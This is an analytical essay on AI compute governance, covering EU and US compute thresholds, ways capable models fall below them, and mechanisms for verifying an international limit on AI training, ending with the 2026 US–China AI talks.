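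The Commission's response to companies that have not published summaries of their training data will be a fairly clear test of its political will. Anyone can check whether a summary is online, so the AI Office doesn't need rare expertise to detect a breach. If companies ignore the formal requests and the Commission still imposes no penalty after a reasonable period, a shortage of AI researchers will not explain the inaction. A slow investigation into whether a laboratory has properly assessed the risk of losing control of a model would be much harder to interpret, because the delay could reflect a lack of either expertise or will.

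### The American reporting scheme

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. Reaching that total would take 50,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The order separately required companies to report large computing clusters, but only if the machines exchanged data at over 100 gigabits a second. It also called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

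The order did not ban any model or require a licence, and only a handful of companies were near the threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order four months later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the order proved such reporting is administratively feasible. That is probably right for a few cooperative companies, but the scheme ended before anyone could test how accurate or complete the reports would be.

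The reporting duty ended because the new president did not want it, not because the government lacked capacity. An agency was already in place to receive the reports, and the companies knew how much compute they used for training. This was not forbearance in Holland's sense, since the administration openly repealed the duty instead of leaving it unenforced. The duty rested on an executive order, which a president can easily issue without Congress and the next president can easily revoke.

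State legislatures have partly filled the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. All developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

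New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. The act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states rely on developers to calculate whether the law covers them. Their fines are also much smaller than Europe's. A company with $10 billion in turnover could face a European fine of $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The federal government, which had declined to regulate, now opposes the states that do. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

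### How capable models can stay below a threshold

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms were halving the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. If that pace held from August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, to December 2026, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP to train could now be matched with about 9 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold.

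DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is an early example. It has 671 billion parameters, but the formula counts only the 37 billion it uses for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, this gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the compute used to train Meta's Llama model. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that V3 outperformed the Llama model on most benchmarks.

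Meanwhile, the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, it would have increased roughly 25-fold since the Act entered into force. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models far behind the leaders, while missing newer ones as capable as those that originally worried legislators.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, widens the gap. The European Commission tells providers to leave out the compute that trained the large model. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of private training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating them all takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.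 The small model's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, even if training the large model took ten times that much. New York's legislature tried to cover this case in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which included models distilled from larger ones at a cost of more than $5 million.

Developers can also spread training over many sites. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the European threshold, so it did not show that anyone could train a leading model this way. The AI Act counts total operations, and spreading the work does not reduce them. Spreading the work mainly makes undeclared training harder to detect, and it would have weakened the American rule on clusters. Three data centres with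 40,000 H100s each would together exceed that rule's limit of 10^20 operations a second, but none would do so alone.

The hardest problem for training thresholds is the compute that developers use after training. A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or tries a question many times and picks the best result. Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that, on problems a small model could already sometimes solve, extra compute at this stage let it outperform a model 14 times larger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the possible effect with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it uses more compute per answer.

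The European and American thresholds exclude the compute a model uses to produce answers, though the total can be very large. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 2 × 10^15 operations on one answer. Five billion such answers take 10^25 operations, the amount of training compute that triggers the European rules. A developer can also increase the compute per answer long after reporting its training compute to the regulator.

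### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds reply that compute only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. Ansari accepts thresholds as a useful "pre-screen", to be followed by tests of what a model can do and monitoring after its release. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A threshold also spares most small developers from expensive duties without an official having to examine their models.

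This reply is convincing for models above the threshold, where an unnecessary notification is a small burden and the provider can contest its classification. It is less convincing for efficient models below the threshold, because the Commission can designate one only after noticing it and showing that its capabilities are equivalent. As algorithms improve, classification will depend less on a simple calculation by developers and more on difficult judgements by the AI Office's small staff.

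The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it is not clear whether it should raise or lower it. Some researchers recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP, which would let the Office concentrate on a few leading developers. That makes sense if the main danger comes from new abilities that appear first in the largest models. If the concern is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the compute needed to reach it falls every year, and a higher threshold would miss more of the models that have it.

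## Checking an international limit on AI computing

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of AI models, each could already confirm that the other had switched off its largest known data centres. It would be much harder to confirm that a running data centre was doing only permitted work, or to find smaller, undeclared sites. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted several, mostly because they fear that developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it.

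Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, propose one of the strictest limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, and inspectors would monitor runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, while a thousand could do it in a month. An owner who respected the cap could therefore hardly break the training limit.

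To check whether a rival is complying with a treaty that limits AI computing, a government needs a full list of the rival's chips, a way to find chips missing from the list, and evidence of what the listed chips are doing. It also needs a response ready for when it finds a violation.

### Declaring data centres and chips

New chips are the easiest to list because few factories make them. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories produce the processors for the world's AI chips, and proposed tracking everything that leaves them. China's own chip plants would need inspectors too. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that this supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and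 59 makers worldwide, while many steps in AI hardware have one to three.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that states might have to declare every cutting-edge AI chip, and the machines that make such chips, to an international body. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, and states would report its location and specifications. States could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage or disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them.

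Chips that companies have already sold are harder to list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in Chinese hands, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Smuggled chips would be a particular problem, because Beijing would have to admit to holding them and American officials would have no honest sales record to compare with a Chinese declaration.

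Scher hopes that most owners would register their chips if domestic law required it, because stocks above the cap are expensive and mostly belong to companies. This is reasonable within one country, but American officials could not easily tell whether Chinese owners had obeyed, or whether the Chinese government had wanted them to.

### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of a treaty to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to find sites housing about 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and legal powers should do much better. But satellites reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts. A site of that size could hold roughly 10,000 H100s, which is 625 times the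 MIRI treaty's cap. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in about three days.

Satellite images may not distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Infrared images may help because a working data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day. Intelligence agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable an underwater data centre would be.

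For smaller sites, a treaty would have to rely more on whistleblowers and inspectors. Most drafts protect whistleblowers, and several allow challenge inspections, in which one state names a suspicious building and inspectors visit it. Both become less effective as sites shrink, because a small site has fewer employees who might report it and looks more like the buildings around it.

If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the treaty began, because the hidden stock could not grow afterwards. That stock could still become more dangerous as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain each year. At that pace, each chip would in effect do the work of 27 after three years, so a secret stock too small to matter at first might matter by then.

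### Confirming what declared chips are doing

A shutdown is the easiest limit to check. Once a country has moved its chips into a few monitored buildings, the operator can cut the power to each building from one place, and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. But a shutdown would also end the everyday AI services that run on the same chips. The MIRI treaty would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. At first they would do this through continuous physical access to the chips.

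Inspectors can't tell what a server is calculating by looking at it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent sources of evidence. Security features inside the chip could record its work, devices on the network cables could copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure power use. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

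The methods that depend on people are closest to being ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. If each of the three had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, a violator would escape detection one time in eight. In practice their failures would be related, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

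Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor chips, six verify claims about them and seven enforce rules. It rates their readiness on a four-point scale adapted from the one engineers use for new technology.

| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | On-site inspection, export controls, rough power monitoring |
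| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registry, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Meters inside chips, proof of training, off-switches |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Ansari puts six mechanisms at the core of a multilateral treaty, and most of them are among the least mature. Governments could use only two soon, on-site inspection and supply-chain controls. The other four (meters, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches) still require research. These ratings are one author's reading of published work, and secret government programmes may be further ahead.

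A domestic regulator can mostly rely on a cloud company's billing records because it can punish the company for lying. A rival state cannot punish the company and has to assume that the company's own government may have ordered it to lie, so it needs evidence that even a government could not easily forge.

Proof of training would give inspectors some evidence of how a model was trained. A developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and record the data used between them. An inspector would pick a few intervals at random, repeat that part of the training on computers that both sides trust, and check that the result matched the next saved copy. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. But existing versions are not provably secure, and governments would still have to build the trusted computers.

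Another method limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. In a large training run, the groups have to share their corrections to the model at each step, while a group that answers users' questions has little to share. A slow connection between groups of, say, 64 chips would therefore hinder training much more than ordinary use. Newer techniques for training models across distant sites weaken this method because they need far less communication.

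### Counting operations inside the chip

A meter inside a chip would count the operations it performs, so inspectors would not have to infer the number from electricity use or the owner's records. The H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's basic software can access them. They might suit a regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but they would not satisfy a government that distrusts the owner.

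In one design by James Petrie, thousands of small security blocks across the chip each hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. When a block's allowance reaches zero, it stops the part of the chip it controls until an authority issues a new signed licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks each block would need more than 40,000 transistors once it has defences against an attacker who reads its secrets from its power use.

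Petrie and colleagues have also proposed a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which places a second chip, the guarantee processor, beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor. It can count operations, check the total against a rule and sign a record of the result. An inspector could read the signed total without seeing the model or its training data. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it may also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

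One well-protected enclosure is easier to defend than thousands of exposed blocks, but a single flaw in it would defeat the whole system. The enclosure might also slow the AI chip, and no published work has measured by how much. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

Nobody has built a working version of either design. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough chips would have them about 4 years after that. If work began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be in wide use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can require new features in every chip only while a few companies make all the chips, and Ansari thinks this leverage could fade as early as 2032 or as late as 2036. Baker and colleagues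 note that some network devices and power sensors could be fitted to existing chips, which would avoid the wait for a new generation of chips.

### Why evidence of tampering may be enough

No chip can withstand every attack by a government with its own semiconductor laboratory, but the laboratory would have to alter thousands of chips one at a time to use them in a forbidden training run. Ansari therefore argues that chips covered by a treaty don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find later.

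Nuclear inspection is the model for checking such a limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared material, visits sites, monitors them remotely and takes environmental samples. It cannot physically prevent a state from diverting uranium, but a state that cheats runs a serious risk of discovery. Chip inspectors could similarly compare serial numbers with a register, examine enclosures and cut open a random sample of chips. Refusing an inspection could itself count as a violation.

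This standard is weakest against a backdoor that a government puts into a chip's design or adds at the factory. Every chip would have the same flaw, none would show signs of damage, and the inspector would have no clean chip for comparison. Each side would have to examine the other's designs and check that finished chips match them, which is one of the unsolved problems Baker and colleagues list.

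The comparison with nuclear inspection has other limits. Border guards can detect uranium by its radiation, but chips give off no comparable signal. A stolen or secretly trained model can also be copied, so inspectors who find the chips may be too late to contain the model. The IAEA took decades to build, and it works only with the consent of the states it inspects.

### Responding to a violation

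Even perfect detection helps only if other states can act in time, and with AI chips they may have very little time. Suppose a government expels the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours and 10^26 in 29 days. Sanctions would take much longer to have an effect.

The MIRI treaty would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but allow states to disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Its drafters acknowledge that letting chips exist at all leaves only a short warning time. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but nobody could use the AI services that the treaty is meant to preserve.

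Off-switches inside chips would be faster than sanctions, but they still require research, and Ansari rates remote disabling as politically speculative. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments for any shutdown. This rule would reassure a state that fears arbitrary shutdowns, but a violator with a vote might be able to delay the response.

In a 2026 essay written in a personal capacity, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who writes about AI risk, suggests building approved data centres in places that other states could attack if cooperation broke down. This would make the threat of enforcement more credible without any new technology. It would also require each government to leave some of its most valuable industrial sites exposed to attack by its main rival.

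### Three proposals and the will they assume

The MIRI treaty is the most demanding proposal. It would limit training and restrict research into better algorithms, possibly for decades, and a council led by the United States and China would run it. Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that the political will did not exist. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and propose starting with measures that build confidence and transparency.

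Belfield's proposal relies more on countries' self-interest. An International AI Agency would check that countries regulate their leading developers, and under a Secure Chips Agreement only countries that passed could import advanced chips. A country that cares little about AI safety might still join to get the chips. The agreement would begin with a chip register, then add random audits and, later, security features inside the chips. The plan assumes that the countries that control the supply would refuse profitable sales to countries that fail the check, and it would work better on importers such as Malaysia than on China. The Chinese government told its own companies to stop buying Nvidia's H20, so it evidently would not accept just any terms to get American chips. Belfield accepts that building these institutions may take "years or decades".

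*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would make forbidden training technically difficult as well as illegal. Chips would stop working after a set number of operations or when their licence expired, a global register would record where they went, and governments would control exports and production. An expert panel would lower the limit as algorithms improved. The paper explicitly does not assume that political will, institutions or mature technology are in place. Its main gap is the detection of hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten later compared eight proposals and credited this one with no method for finding them, although Koopmanschap had helped to write it.

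### Whether will or verification has to come first

Scher and colleagues think political will is the main obstacle, and Carlsmith calls it "the first and most central bottleneck". The best argument for this view is that governments could start with crude methods, such as sending inspectors to chip factories and large data centres and cutting the power wherever they remained unsure. Fifty inspectors at each of the 140 or so largest data centres of 2023 would have come to 7,000 people. Carlsmith notes that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million in the Second World War. On this view, better technology would make a treaty cheaper and less intrusive, but governments could act without it.

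Baker and colleagues argue the opposite, that states may not agree to limits until they can check each other. A government that stops while its rival continues in secret gives up a strategic advantage and may do little to reduce the danger. A refusal to sign for this reason would look like a lack of will but would result from missing technology. They also find that cheaters could probably get around the chip and network methods until researchers make substantial progress.

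An example from Carlsmith helps to show how much checking a government would need. In it, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if the government builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. Carlsmith argues that this can be a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would cheat whatever the other did.

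Suppose the government values a future led by its rival half as much as one it leads itself, and a shared future at the midpoint, 0.75. If both hold back, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. If only the rival races, it is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If only the government races, it is 0.5, and if both race with equal chances of winning, it is 0.35. With p as the probability that the rival complies, holding back is better when

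0.675p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.5p + 0.35(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 46 per cent. Inspection that falls well short of certainty could therefore be enough. But a government that placed almost no value on a future led by its rival would race even if it were sure that the rival was complying, and better verification would not change its mind. Verification thus matters most to governments that fear being cheated but could live with a shared outcome.

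Carlsmith also gives the best case for the third position, that serious political will would still leave dangerous gaps. If algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, a secret project could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years with a tenth of the leader's compute, or in about four and a half years with a hundredth. Stopping this would require checks on research inside another country, and surveillance capable of that would itself be frightening. Scher calls the research ban one of the weak points of the MIRI plan.

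If a treaty eventually allows new models, an American company might have to give its methods to an international body with Chinese staff to show that its next system is safe. If those methods leaked, they would help any undetected secret project. Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, which nobody could realistically bring under full control.

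Whether political will or technical capacity is the main obstacle depends on how long the limit has to last. Carlsmith thinks that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, partly because research would slow down too, but doubts that a pause could last for decades. For a halt of a year or two, governments could do most of the checking with existing methods, so will is the main obstacle. A decade-long limit that let data centres keep running approved programs would need technology that nobody has built, however determined governments were.

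### The US–China talks of 2026

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The AI passages of the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), mention neither hardware nor verification. The announcement did not specify a starting date for the channel, which incidents would trigger it, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

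Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", because it was leading China by at least a year and intended to stay ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This is clear evidence that the United States was unwilling to limit its AI development. Better inspection technology would not change Trump's position, since he was refusing to slow down at all and did not mention a fear that China would cheat.

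Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Counting chips would not help verify this understanding, because the same chip can run a weapon with or without a person in charge.

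None of the commitments reported from Shenzhen concerns data centres, training limits or inspections. The dialogue could still become the kind of confidence-building step that Scher and colleagues would start with. But Washington tightened its chip controls just before the meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that it would keep restricting sales to China. A shared chip register would require Beijing to tell Washington where its chips are while Washington is trying to cut off the supply.
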